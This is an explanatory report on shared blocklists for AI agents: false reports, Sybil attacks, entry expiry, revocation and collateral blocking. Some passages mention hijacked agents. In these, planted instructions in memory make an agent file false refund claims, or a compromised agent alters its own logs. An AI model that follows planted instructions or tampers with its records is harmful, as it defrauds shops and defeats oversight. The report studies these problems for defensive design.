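| Five | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% |

When reporters make the same mistakes in groups of four, requiring three reports is no safer than requiring one, because each group's mistake produces four reports. A list operator who assumed the reporters were independent would expect to list ten innocent agents out of 10,000, but would list about 490.

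Antivirus products do form such groups. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, found that thresholds make verdicts on files more stable, but that some products agree so closely that researchers should not count them separately. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes how researchers rescanned 14,000 files daily for more than a year, looked for products that changed their verdicts at similar times, and found five closely linked groups.

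Researchers haven't agreed on a threshold even for files. *Maat* (2020) notes that some researchers called an Android app malicious if one product flagged it, while others required four. A threshold that works may also stop working when VirusTotal changes the products it uses. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of Android apps, treats one or two detections as a possible false alarm and eight or more as much stronger evidence.

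A high threshold also lets guilty agents through. Most addresses in the threat-intelligence feeds appeared in only one feed, so a rule that required two feeds to agree would have excluded them. An agent that cheats each shop only once might never collect three reports, and the second shop would lose its money because one report wasn't enough to block the agent.

### Invented reporters and machine-written reports

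The calculation assumes that each report comes from a real and separate organisation. If anyone can sign up, one person can open as many accounts as the threshold requires, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If an account costs $2, an attacker needs $6 to meet a threshold of three and $200 to meet a threshold of 100. Hardly any guilty agent would have 100 honest victims who all reported it, so raising the threshold hinders honest reporters more than the attacker. The open abuse database that accepts reports without proof of identity is exposed to this attack.

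AI makes it easy to write reports that seem to come from different people. A language model could produce 1,000 accounts of a fictitious refund fraud, each with its own wording, dates and order numbers. If each one took ten minutes to check, the batch would take about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. This would delay the handling of real warnings even if staff rejected every fake report.

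Machine-written reports are not always bad, however. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recall that in 2025, AI-generated reports of invented flaws flooded programmes that pay people to find software bugs. By 2026 the problem seemed to have gone. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI, although AI still wrote many of the reports.

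This improvement may not carry over to reports about agents. A developer can test a reported bug by running the program, so an invented bug is fairly easy to expose. But a list operator can't rerun last Tuesday's visit by the travel company's agent, whose memory and instructions may have changed since. Better language models also help a liar write a more plausible accusation.

### What a report must contain

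The 23 experts behind *Beyond Predictable Paths* set out what investigators need to know about an attack on an agent. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for the sequence of events that led to the incident rather than just the final act. Their list includes:

- the agent's messages, its reasoning, and the data it read or changed, with the origin of outside data;
- the tools it could use, the tools it actually used, and what it did to the underlying computer system;
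- how much freedom its designers allowed it, and how much it had during the incident;
- its identity and permissions, and the chain of people or agents that gave it the task;
- any other agents involved, and their messages to each other.

In the refund fraud, the record of where the outside data came from would be decisive, because it would lead the investigator to the review at the first shop. The same record could also show the text someone used to steer an agent into a decoy.

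The operator holds most of this information, so a shop can't supply it. A list that accepted only complete reports would shut out most victims. A better rule might require the shop to report what it saw, then give the operator a chance to supply the rest. This works only if the operator has kept its records. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker plants instructions gradually.

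The paper does not discuss framing an innocent agent, but it describes other attacks on reporting. A compromised agent could alter its own logs, or an attacker who knows the reporting rules could design an attack that leaves no sign in a report. Someone could also attack a company that has a duty to report, hoping the report will reveal its secrets. Publishing only totals reduces that risk, but an attacker could file carefully chosen reports and use the totals to work out details of a competitor's incident. If agents write or analyse the reports, an attacker might trick those agents into leaking information.

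Solving some of these problems can make a blocklist work less well. For example, the experts prefer standard categories to free text because they want to protect privacy. But a report that contains only "fraud, online shop, medium severity" is very easy to fake and gives the accused operator almost nothing to answer.

### How well the defences work

Requiring evidence makes it harder to file a false report. If the first shop had to attach the false refund claim, signed with the travel company's key, a rival that had never received such a claim would have nothing to attach. The signature would have to cover the contents of the claim, or the rival could attach a genuine signature to an invented claim. Ordinary logs and screenshots are weaker evidence because whoever files the report can make them up.

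If an attacker steers a victim into a trap, evidence of contact doesn't protect the victim, because the contact really happened. Li and colleagues therefore advise email list operators to read samples of the mail their traps receive, verify the sender, and compare several traps before listing anyone. Reading a single message would have cleared the researchers' servers, since the emails explained the experiment. Similarly, a decoy for agents could report an agent's actions as well as its arrival.

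Accepting reports only from known organisations keeps out invented reporters, but a known organisation can still lie or be fooled by an attacker. Kaspersky was respected when other companies apparently copied its false verdicts, and Zhu and colleagues found that antivirus products hand-picked as trustworthy did not always perform well. The rule would also exclude small shops that nobody has vetted, even though they may be the first to meet a new fraud. A list's operators could treat reports from these shops as leads, and block an agent only after a known organisation confirms them.

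Requiring independent sources helps against copied reports. To judge independence, a list operator could check which sources tend to report the same agents at the same time, a method used on antivirus products. Four shops that use the same fraud-detection service should perhaps count as one source. But independent sources can still be wrong for the same reason. If an attacker steers the travel company's agent into three companies' decoys, all three will truthfully report it.

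Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false alarms had become much less of a problem for antivirus companies, partly because the companies no longer accepted competitors' verdicts so readily. AVG's former technology chief said that waves of doctored files had arrived about four times a year for four years, and stopped after AVG added filters and improved its detection. Shops can't check an agent's past conduct as easily as an antivirus company can check a file, but they can compare a flag with what the agent is doing on their own site.

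Penalties for false reports could deter people who lie for profit. A reporter might pay a deposit and lose it if the report proved false, or the list's operators might give less weight to that reporter in future. But these penalties would also punish honest mistakes. The networks that complained about Tor's relays would have lost their deposits, while the attacker would have lost nothing because it filed no complaint. The first shop already gains nothing by reporting the refund fraud, and even a small chance of losing a deposit could persuade it to keep quiet.

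Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation rules, which require people to report incidents and protect them from punishment when they do. The operators of an agent blocklist could likewise excuse honest errors and penalize only reporters who knowingly lied. They would have to prove intent, which is hard if the accused reporter can say that a machine wrote the report or that an attacker fooled them too.

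Subscribers can also make poisoning less rewarding by responding less severely to a single unconfirmed entry. A shop could let a newly flagged agent keep buying luggage tags but hold its refund claims until someone had phoned the operator. A false flag would then delay a refund instead of shutting the travel company out, and the company would have time to appeal. But a fraudulent agent could also keep using the shop for other purposes in the meantime.

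## How do entries go out of date, and does expiry solve it?

A blocklist entry can become wrong within days because the agent, its address or its key has changed. Expiry dates limit how long such errors last, but they also readmit agents that are still dangerous. If half of all entries go stale within a week, entries that last 30 days are stale for 68% of that time on average. Shortening the term to seven days reduces this to 28%, but half of the agents are still dangerous when their entries expire.

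Suppose a list operator adds the travel company's agent on the day it files the false claims. That entry can go out of date in at least five ways:

- The entry names a network address, and the cloud provider gives that address to another customer.
- The travel company clears the fraudster's instruction from the agent's memory, but doesn't tell the list operator.
- The entry names a model, and the developer releases an update under the same name that ignores hidden instructions.
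- The entry names a signing key, and the travel company replaces the key.
- The list operator loses interest and stops maintaining the list.

A stale entry for an address or a repaired agent blocks someone innocent, while one for an old key blocks nobody but may leave subscribers thinking it still protects them.

### How long entries outlast the abuse

Some network addresses change hands within a day. RIPE Labs' *reasons dynamic addresses change* describes internet providers that give customers new addresses on a schedule, usually every 24 hours or a multiple of that. *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) warned that many blocklisted addresses might be invalid after a single day. But more than 60% of the computers in that two-month study kept the same address throughout, so a short expiry time would suit some addresses much better than others.

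List operators already remove many reassigned addresses quickly. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) reported that 77% of the listed addresses that providers reassign from customer to customer came off the lists within two days, compared with 42% of all listed addresses. But *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined 151 public blocklists and found that entries for reused addresses could affect legitimate users for up to 44 days.

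Most reported abuse is brief. Zhao, Ikram and colleagues (2019) collected 51.6 million reports about 662,000 addresses from 2007 to 2017 for *A Decade of Mal-Activity Reporting*. Active periods averaged a week for 86.4% of the addresses, and 97.7% of addresses dropped out of the reports within two weeks. A 30-day entry, like the longest in the HADES study, would have remained on a blocklist after nearly all of these addresses had dropped out of the reports.

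A lack of new reports doesn't prove that the abuse has ended, however. The attacker may have moved to another address, or may be waiting for the entry to expire. In *BLAG*, Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu followed 157 blocklists for 11 months in 2016 and found that an average of 29.3% of listed addresses returned to the same list after coming off it. The average gap was nine days, and 91% of the returns came within 30 days. Some of these addresses may have had new owners who also misbehaved, but many of the removals were probably premature.

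No comparable measurements seem to exist for blocklisted agents. The closest evidence concerns the tools they use. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) studied the official registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call outside software. Bharti's automatic scanner had judged each tool by its short description in the registry, and 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts (4%) applied to text that the registry no longer published.

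Only 13 of the 747 outdated entries were past their expiry date, so expiry alone would have caught fewer than 2% of them. About half had been out of date from the start because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry, and an expiry date can't correct an entry based on old information. These figures count entries with outdated text, not wrong verdicts, since a tool can become dangerous while its description stays the same.

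### Lists that blocked everyone

An abandoned list can do far more damage than a single stale entry. In August 2003, after attackers had flooded the servers of several email blocklists for weeks, Joe Jared, who ran the popular Osirusoft list, gave up and set it to report every address on the internet as listed. Jon Lewis (2003), in *relays.osirusoft.com*, reproduced what seemed to be the new entry: an asterisk, which matches any address, and the text "Please stop using relays.osirusoft.com". Receiving servers could store each result for 24 hours.

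The effect was so drastic that some people suspected a break-in. In *Someone hacked anti-spam database. World bouncing email*, Scheidell (2003) passed on a report that subscribers, including the US Federal Trade Commission, were refusing all email. Larholm (2003) replied in the same thread that nobody had hacked the list. Jared could no longer update it properly, and most of its subscribers had not known about the attacks. Osirusoft's website later asked people whose mail had bounced to tell the subscriber responsible.

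ORDB, a list of mail servers that would forward anyone's messages, shut down on 18 December 2006. Many administrators didn't notice, and their mail servers kept querying it for 15 months. On 25 March 2008 it began returning "listed" for every address, and servers that still used it immediately refused all incoming mail (Siles, 2008, *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses*). Many spam filters included ORDB by default. One administrator, whose mailing-list question Ralph (2008) answered, had added it only recently. Aarnio (2008), in *emails in jeopardy*, counted about a dozen domains rejecting mail because of it.

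The operators of a third list, AHBL, took a milder step first. They emptied the list on 29 March 2014 so that it no longer blocked anyone, according to Vamsoft's *DNSBL AHBL shuts down* (2014). But lookups continued, and in a website notice that Dennis copied into *Must remove dnsbl.ahbl.org from external spamlist*, the operators explained that the load was still too high to justify the cost of answering. In January 2015, AHBL also began to answer "listed" for every address.

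Even that hardly reduced the number of lookups, as far as Levine knew when he wrote *When DNSBLs go bad* (2015). He explains that many administrators ask friends which lists to use, copy the names into their settings and then forget about them. Word to the Wise's *AHBL Wildcards the Internet* (2015) adds that many servers use lists only as part of a score. A false "listed" result then worsens every message's score slightly without stopping the mail, so the administrator may never notice.

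Three years earlier, *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) had advised list operators never to close this way. It recommended at least a month of warnings, followed by a shutdown in which lookups get no answer. Levine had once agreed, but came to think that subscribers needed a stronger push to repair their software. That push also harms people who send mail to subscribers, because these senders never chose the list and can't remove it from the subscribers' software. The operator of another list, rbl.iprange.net, still chose to block everyone when it closed in January 2018, as Jon Lewis (2018) complained.

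SORBS closed more carefully in June 2024. More than 200,000 organisations used its data, according to Red Sky Alliance's *SORBS Shut Down*. Its founder, Michelle Sullivan, announced in *sorbs is gone* that its owner, the security company Proofpoint, would empty the lists and move the domain to servers set aside for the shutdown. heise's *Blocked out* reported that mail administrators still worried that spammers would acquire the domain. A new owner could have decided which senders to block at every organisation that had forgotten to remove SORBS from its settings.

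A closed blocklist can end up blocking all mail without malice on anyone's part. Levine describes speculators who buy a list's lapsed domain and direct every lookup to a "for sale" page. Some mail servers treat any answer as "listed", so they start refusing everything. Lewis and Sergeant therefore advise the operator of a closing list to keep its domain registered indefinitely.

The same thing could happen with AI agents. A shop might install a plug-in that checks a blocklist, then forget which list it uses. If the list later returned "listed" for every agent, the shop would turn away all its customers' agents and might notice only a drop in sales.

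Levine proposes that each subscriber's software look up the standard test entries automatically, perhaps once a week, and stop using any list that returns a wrong result. This wouldn't detect a list whose server is still running but whose entries nobody has updated for a year. Operators of agent blocklists could also sign each edition with a date after which subscribers' software must ignore it. An abandoned list would then stop protecting its subscribers, but it would also stop blocking innocent agents.

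### How long should an entry last?

Lewis and Sergeant recommend that most entries expire unless the reason for them persists. They suggest very short lifetimes for automatic lists that detect abuse quickly, because such a list will soon catch an offender again. Entries for known bad actors can last much longer.

A simple model shows what a list operator gains and loses by choosing a shorter lifetime. Suppose entries become wrong at a constant rate of r per day, and each entry stands for T days. The probability that an entry is still right after t days is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the T days gives the share of listed time during which the entry is right. The rest is the stale share:

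Stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT).

If half the entries go stale within seven days, r is ln 2 / 7, or about 0.099 per day. The table uses this rate and assumes that each time a dangerous agent's entry expires, the agent harms one more victim and the list operator then relists it immediately.

| Each entry lasts | Share of listed time that is stale | Agents still dangerous at expiry | Days of wrongful blocking per agent | Extra victims per 100 agents |
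|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% | 91% | 0.5 | 961 |
| 7 days | 28% | 50% | 3.9 | 100 |
| 14 days | 46% | 25% | 8.6 | 33 |
| 30 days | 68% | 5% | 21.5 | 5 |
| 90 days | 89% | 0.01% | 79.9 | 0 |

Shortening the lifetime of entries from 30 days to seven would spare each agent's operator almost 18 days of wrongful blocking, but would lead to about 95 more victims per 100 agents. If each victim loses a $30 refund, the extra fraud costs about $28 per agent. The shorter lifetime is worthwhile if a day of wrongful blocking costs an operator more than about $1.60. The travel company would surely lose more than that if every subscribing shop refused its orders. If each fraud cost $3,000, the threshold would be about $160 a day, and a longer lifetime might be better.

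Shared lists miss most attackers, so it is optimistic to assume that the list operator catches a returning agent after one offence. If catching the agent took ten frauds, the threshold in the refund example would rise to about $16 a day.

A constant rate is also unrealistic. The travel company might repair its hijacked agent within an hour, while a dishonest operator might keep cheating for years. A list could start with entries that expire quickly and make them last longer for repeat offenders, although that would also prolong the harm from repeated poisoning.

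#### What a company's own records suggest

Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023), in *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, used traffic from a company with more than 300,000 employees to work out how long to keep indicators. Only 5,789 of the company's about 14 million indicators ever appeared in its traffic. For each possible lifetime, the researchers added the cost of monitoring the indicators to the cost of the sightings the company would have missed.

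The best lifetime for an indicator depended heavily on the cost of a miss. If a miss cost 10,000 times as much as monitoring one indicator for a day, the company should have kept each indicator for 248 days. Below about 2,150 times, monitoring wasn't worth the expense, and above about 10.5 million times, the company should have kept every indicator for the full 724 days of the study. Tostes and colleagues also found reason to drop network addresses sooner than file hashes.

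Those lifetimes would probably be too long for a list that blocks agents automatically. Tostes and colleagues counted what indicators cost the company that monitors them, including staff time spent on false alarms. When a shop blocks an agent by mistake, the agent's operator suffers much of the harm, so a shop that considered only its own costs would keep entries too long.

#### Fading entries and checks for changes

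An entry can expire gradually. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) describes a scoring model for MISP, a free platform for sharing threat intelligence, in which an indicator's score declines with age. Similarly, a shop could refuse all orders from a listed agent on the first day, hold only its refund claims after a week, and ignore the entry after a month. BLAG uses a similar score for addresses that have already come off a list, because recent offenders are the most likely to return.

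Bharti recommends rechecking a verdict whenever the text behind it changes, and rescanning the whole registry regularly. The scanner can detect a change by comparing hashes. A list of agents could use the same method with hashes of each agent's model, instructions and tools, if the operator or hosting company supplied trustworthy hashes.

A change should start a review, though, not remove the entry automatically. Otherwise, a fraudster could get off the list by adding a comma to the agent's instructions. Bharti points out that a new hash doesn't show whether the change was a repair or an attempt to escape the verdict, so the scanner marks an old failing verdict as stale but leaves it as a fail.

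### What happened when browsers relied on revocation

The issuer of a credential can revoke it, and it should then stop working everywhere. This doesn't require anyone to guess how long a danger will last. Websites have used revocation for decades. A certificate authority signs a certificate confirming that a particular key belongs to a website, and revokes the certificate if, for example, someone steals the key.

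A browser has to find out about the revocation, either by downloading the authority's list of revoked certificates or by asking the authority about the certificate it has received. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), Liu, Tome and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that desktop browsers often failed to check for revocation and mobile browsers never did. This mattered because authorities had revoked about 8% of unexpired certificates.

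Many browsers that did check accepted the certificate if they got no answer. Refusing it would have made websites unreachable whenever an authority's server broke down. But in 2012 Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because an attacker who can intercept someone's connection to a website can often block the check as well.

A shop that checked agents' credentials would have the same problem. If the issuer's server didn't respond, the shop could turn away a paying customer's agent or let in one whose credential the issuer had revoked. Checking with the issuer at each visit would also let it see where every agent shops.

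#### Compact lists sent in advance

Browser makers can avoid these live checks by sending revocations to browsers in advance. Chrome already did this in 2015, but Liu and colleagues found that its list covered only 0.35% of revocations. A full list would have been too large to send to every user.

A 2017 design called CRLite made full coverage practical. It compresses the revoked certificates into a filter that recognises all of them but also wrongly matches some valid ones. A second filter records those errors, a third corrects the second, and so on until no errors remain. Mozilla began using a version of CRLite in Firefox in 2025, and it needs only about 300 kilobytes of data a day.

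CRLite compresses the list of revoked website certificates into small filters. This works because public logs record nearly all website certificates, so CRLite's builders can test the filters against every logged certificate and correct any false matches. Nobody keeps a complete public log of AI agents' credentials, so a compressed blocklist could match an innocent agent that the list's builders didn't know to test.

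#### Certificates that soon expire

Authorities have also shortened the life of certificates, so that a missed revocation matters less. Since 15 March 2026, industry rules have limited new website certificates to 200 days. The limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last about six days, and authorities don't have to provide revocation information for certificates that last a week or less.

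*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) found 675,000 certificates that were still valid after the registration of their domain names had lapsed, so a former owner could still hold a working certificate for a domain that someone else had since bought. Certificate authorities had revoked only 4.3% of these certificates, but revocation cut the median time that those remained usable by 82 days, or 92%. The rest remained a risk until they expired, and most of them had 90-day lifetimes.

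Short-lived credentials would help with agents too, but only if someone can refuse to renew them. Software usually renews certificates automatically. If the travel company's agent got a new credential every hour without any check on its behaviour, it could keep filing false claims all day.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

A theft in August 2025 showed both how effective revocation can be and how much damage a delay can do. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites, held tokens that gave it access to its customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where companies store information about their own customers. Attackers stole these tokens and, according to Google's threat-intelligence team, used them from 8 August to at least 18 August to copy data from Salesforce accounts. The team reported that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

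On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. That stopped anyone from using them at any affected company, which would have been hard to do with a blocklist of the attackers' network addresses. But by then the attackers had been able to copy data for at least ten days.

The stolen data also contained other credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys that people had pasted into support requests. Salesforce couldn't revoke these because it hadn't issued them. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the data and replaced them. Other victims had to search their records too.

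The attackers used the Drift chat assistant's tokens directly, so the assistant didn't have to misbehave, and flagging its behaviour wouldn't have caught the theft. Flagging the tokens could have helped if a victim had noticed the copying on the first day and told Salesforce.

### Passing revocations between organisations

The Shared Signals Framework, which the OpenID Foundation completed in September 2025, is a standard way for organisations to send each other warnings.

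1. Two organisations set up a channel and agree which kinds of event to report.
2. When something changes, the sender transmits a signed message that identifies the account or session and the event, such as "session revoked" or "credential changed".
3. The recipient checks the signature and decides what to do.

If the travel company's agent logged in to several shops through one identity provider, the provider could tell them all to end the agent's sessions without waiting for the shops' own login tokens to expire. The message also refers to an account the shop already knows, which avoids much of the confusion over names that affects blocklists. But a shop without a channel to that provider wouldn't get the message, and a shop that did could still ignore it.

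The problem is harder when agents delegate work. Suppose the travel company's agent gives a helper agent permission to buy only luggage tags. Some credentials allow this without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may not know that the helper exists. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) cites the OpenID Foundation's view that revocation across such chains of delegation is "largely unsolved".

One solution is to make helpers' credentials depend on their parent agent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme where a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still active. If the proofs stop, the credentials of the agents below it lapse after a limited time. Shutting down the travel company's main agent would then also stop its helpers, even those that nobody had recorded.

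But a helper may work for more than one organisation. If a hotel chain has also authorised it, the travel company's problem shouldn't stop the hotel's bookings. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes revoking a single delegation, so the helper stays active as long as someone else still authorises it. If nobody does, it must stop, even if its authorisations came from different companies.

Agents also act so quickly that even a short delay can allow harm. An agent that makes 100 requests a second could make 6,000 in the minute before its credential expired. The design in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* includes limits on the number of operations. A credential good for 50 requests would stop the same agent after half a second, but an honest agent working at that rate would have to renew its credential every half second.

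### When the issuer is slow or dishonest

Revocation depends on the issuer's willingness to act. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator issues its own key. The travel company could revoke its key as soon as it learned of the hijacking, but a fraudster has no reason to revoke a key that still brings in money. If the fraudster's agent gets its credentials from a hosting company instead, that company can revoke them, but it may be slow to do so when the fraudster is a paying customer.

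An honest issuer may not know about the misconduct, as OpenAI didn't during the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack also used other people's credentials, which only the services that issued them could revoke.

A blocklist doesn't need the issuer's consent. The second shop can refuse the fraudster's key as soon as it receives a flag from the first, even if the hosting company is still investigating. But a fraudster who controls the keys can replace the listed one within minutes, which makes the entry out of date.

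## Who else is blocked along with the target?

A blocklist entry applies to everyone who shares the identifier it names, so even a correct entry can block thousands of innocent people. This is called collateral blocking. In February 2024, Italian internet providers blocked one network address as part of a campaign against pirated football, making more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy, according to *90th Minute* by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues. Innocent agents can also be listed by mistake. If only one agent in a thousand is dangerous, most of the agents that even a good detector flags will be harmless, so a shop will often do better to check a flagged agent's refund claims than to turn the agent away.

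### Visitors who share an address

Many internet providers have too few addresses to give each customer one, so several households may share an address. Ramanathan and colleagues looked for shared addresses on 151 public blocklists. Their program sent messages to users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and counted an address as shared if at least two users answered from it at the same time. About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and the researchers found 29,700 in all. List operators removed them after ten days on average.

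For most of these addresses, the program found only two users. It found ten or more at just 2.2% of them, and the highest count was 78. These are minimum figures, because the program could not detect anyone who didn't use BitTorrent. The researchers also surveyed 65 network operators, and 59% said they used blocklists to block traffic directly. If they blocked a shared address, everyone behind it would lose access because of one user.

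Newer measurements suggest that far more people share addresses. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, used the logs of a large content delivery network, a company that serves web pages from computers near their visitors. One household's requests come in irregular bursts, but the combined requests of many households rise and fall smoothly over the day. They looked for this smooth pattern and estimated that addresses showing it generally had at least 50 to 100 subscribers each. In July 2025, these addresses were only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses but sent 41.1% of IPv4 requests. Their share of requests was 29% in Europe and 97% in Somalia.

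Websites already treat people at shared addresses worse than others. Giotsas and Fayed studied Cloudflare traffic in *One IP address, many users*. On average, bots made 7% of the requests from addresses that internet providers share among customers, compared with 13.1% from other addresses. Yet websites limited the rate of requests from the shared addresses three times as often, probably because many websites set one limit per address. If a shop allows each address 100 requests a minute, 200 customers sharing one can exceed the limit by each opening a single page. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on shared addresses, so these limits affect people there most.

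Agents will often share addresses too, because many run on cloud platforms. Hsu and colleagues found that cloud providers sent about 12% of the traffic from heavily shared IPv4 addresses, largely through proxy services, which relay other people's requests. A large company can give its agents their own addresses and signing keys, so it is less likely than a hobbyist renting space on a shared platform to lose access because of a stranger's agent.

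### Websites that share an address

Blocking a website's IP address can also block other websites on the same server. The damage depends on how carefully the list operator chooses addresses. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) compared several IP blocklists and found that the most carefully compiled one had the largest share of addresses that hosted only one website. It concluded that the best lists caused only minimal collateral damage.

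Under Italy's Piracy Shield, the system behind the 40,000 lost websites, copyright holders submit IP addresses and domain names, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes without first checking whether the request is justified. Sommese and colleagues reconstructed the list from a leaked copy and found 10,918 IP addresses, 98.6% of which were still blocked in June 2025. Pirates had only rented many of these addresses, so the next customer to rent one could be blocked too.

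APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025), a summary of the same research, recommends blocking domain names before addresses and setting a time limit on each block. Blocking a name is usually more precise, but many people can also depend on a single name. In October 2024, a copyright holder submitted a name that Google used to deliver files, and Google Drive and YouTube stopped working in Italy for several hours.

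Blocking whole hosting companies does much more damage than blocking home internet providers. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) estimates what a censor would lose by blocking Snowflake, a tool that evades censorship by routing traffic through volunteers' computers. Home and mobile providers' networks contained over 80% of the volunteers' computers but less than 10% of the popular websites a censor might want to keep available. Hosting companies' networks contained less than 15% of the computers and over 80% of the websites. A censor could therefore block half of Snowflake with little damage, but the damage rose sharply once the blocklist included Amazon's network.

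Many agents run on such hosting networks alongside unrelated software. A shop that refuses visitors from Amazon's network turns away every agent and business service that connects from there, though it doesn't take any websites offline.

### UCEPROTECT and deliberate collateral blocking

Some list operators block innocent parties on purpose, to make a provider act against its worst customers. The email blocklist UCEPROTECT lists single addresses at Level 1, ranges of addresses at Level 2, and a provider's entire network at Level 3. Palisade's *Email blocklist · UCEPROTECT-Network* explains that a Level 3 entry has no fixed end date. It lapses when the provider reduces the number of its addresses on Level 1, which an individual customer cannot do.

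UCEPROTECT tells these customers that they have done nothing wrong. It answers the question of who is responsible for a listing with "YOU ARE NOT!" and adds that "you have chosen a provider not acting fast enough on abusers" (quoted in Bukauskas, 2021, *UCEPROTECT DNSBL possibly abusive practice and RIPEStat Blacklist entries widget*). The argument is that only the provider can disconnect a spammer, and will do so if enough customers complain or leave.

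Innocent customers have objected for years. In *UCEProtect Level 3*, a 2009 discussion among network operators, D'Arcy Cain wrote that some recipients had blocked his organisation because of another customer of the same large provider, and he called Level 3 "too broad of a brush". Claus von Wolfhausen (2009), representing UCEPROTECT, called it "A boycottlist" and said UCEPROTECT warned subscribers about this. He added, "We can't be responsible for what our users are doing." HetrixTools (2021), a blocklist monitoring service, quotes UCEPROTECT's advice to use Level 3 only as part of a spam score, for instance by adding two points when five mark a message as spam.

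A provider can be listed on Level 3 because of very few of its addresses. Osali (2016), in *listed in UCEProtect level 3 blacklist*, complained that UCEPROTECT had listed his company's whole network when about 0.2% of its addresses were on Level 1. To get it delisted, he could pay roughly 500 euros or wait until a week passed in which none of the company's addresses contacted a spamtrap. Armstrong (2016) advised him to pay and learn from it, arguing that a provider in that position must either have bad customers or be neglecting their security.

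The fees have caused more anger than the size of the blocks. Worbs (2021), in *About whitelisting*, listed fast removal at 89 Swiss francs for Level 1, 249 for Level 2 and 449 for Level 3, and argued that a list operator that charges for removal cannot be neutral. Vittorio Bertola, who works for the software company Open-Xchange, told Bukauskas that blocking a whole provider might be justified if the provider tolerated abuse, but he objected to listing providers on weak evidence and then charging them, which he said looked "a lot like extortion".

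Another participant, Laitinen, pointed out that Level 1 entries expire for free seven days after the abuse stops. But he withdrew his defence of UCEPROTECT after hearing what had happened to Bukauskas. Bukauskas had started to buy an exemption for his cloud server but abandoned the purchase before entering any card details, and UCEPROTECT then listed his home IP address for "Payment attempts with invalid credit cards". Laitinen still thought that, in principle, innocent neighbours were better off being able to pay a small fee than having no way off the list, and that the fee would prompt them to press their provider before paying.

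It is unclear how well this pressure works. Contabo, a hosting company, says in *Why is My IP Address Blacklisted by UCEPROTECT?* that it changed its practices to comply after its addresses appeared on Level 3. Worldstream, another hosting company, tells its customers in *Why we ignore UCEPROTECT listings* (2024) that they have little to worry about because mail systems rarely rely on the list. Both have an interest in reassuring customers. But a boycott needs enough subscribers to hurt the provider, and a list that blocks many innocent senders gives subscribers a reason to leave.

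### Legitimate owners of compromised systems

Sometimes the target is itself a victim. If criminals hack a bakery's website and use it to spread malware, blocking the site protects visitors, but the bakery loses customers. *Indicator of Benignity* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes IOBHunter, a tool that looks for evidence that a flagged domain belongs to a real organisation.

IOBHunter works in three steps.

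1. It searches the web for pages that mention the domain.
2. A language model reads the pages and looks for statements that link the domain to a legitimate organisation.
3. The tool checks whether the page's publisher is trustworthy, if necessary by searching for pages about the publisher, until it reaches a government website.

For example, the tool cleared hillcrestfoods.com because the business directory ZoomInfo linked it to a real company, and a page on the US securities regulator's website mentioned ZoomInfo. This chain seems rather weak, because a regulator that mentions a directory isn't vouching for every company in it. But the tool was rarely wrong in tests.

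During a two-month trial in 2025, IOBHunter found 4,338 domains that Palo Alto Networks had wrongly flagged. A list of the million most popular domains would have cleared only six, so exempting well-known names does little for small businesses. The tool also found 2,051 domains that were legitimate but compromised. Removing these from the blocklist would have exposed visitors to attack, but it would have been unfair to treat their owners as criminals. Liu and colleagues suggest the extra information lets a company choose something between "block" and "allow".

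The travel company's hijacked agent is in the same position as the bakery's website. A background check would show that the company is a real business with real customers, but its agent would still be filing false claims. An entry that marked the agent as compromised would let shops hold its refund claims while still accepting its orders. If shops exempted every agent with a respectable operator, fraudsters would have more reason to hijack those agents.

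### Do false alarms matter if few people meet them?

Infoblox, a company that sells protection against dangerous domains, argues that most false alarms don't matter. Its head of threat intelligence wrote in early 2023 that customers should ask whether errors disrupt their work rather than how many there are. In 2022, customers complained about roughly 50 of the 32 million indicators on Infoblox's lists, or 0.00015%.

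A wrong blocklist entry for a domain that nobody visits does no harm, and Infoblox removes domains that are critical to its customers before it publishes a list. A wrong entry for an agent that never leaves its owner's laptop would be equally harmless.

Complaints are a poor measure of harm, because many people never find out why something failed. Palo Alto Networks confirmed 121,073 false alarms that its users reported from 2019 to 2024. About half of the reports came after more than four months, and 97.7% of the domains had only one report. Errors that each affect few people can evidently last a long time.

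Infoblox also counts complaints from its customers, who are not usually the people it has wrongly listed. It admits that it and several other vendors flagged a legitimate domain that DCipher Analytics registered just after the earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria. This was one error among millions of entries, but it may have been the only one that mattered to the people running the site. On a blocklist for agents, the customers would be the shops. A shop would hardly notice one missing order, so it would have no reason to complain about a wrong entry for the travel company's agent.

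### Why a good detector flags mostly innocent agents

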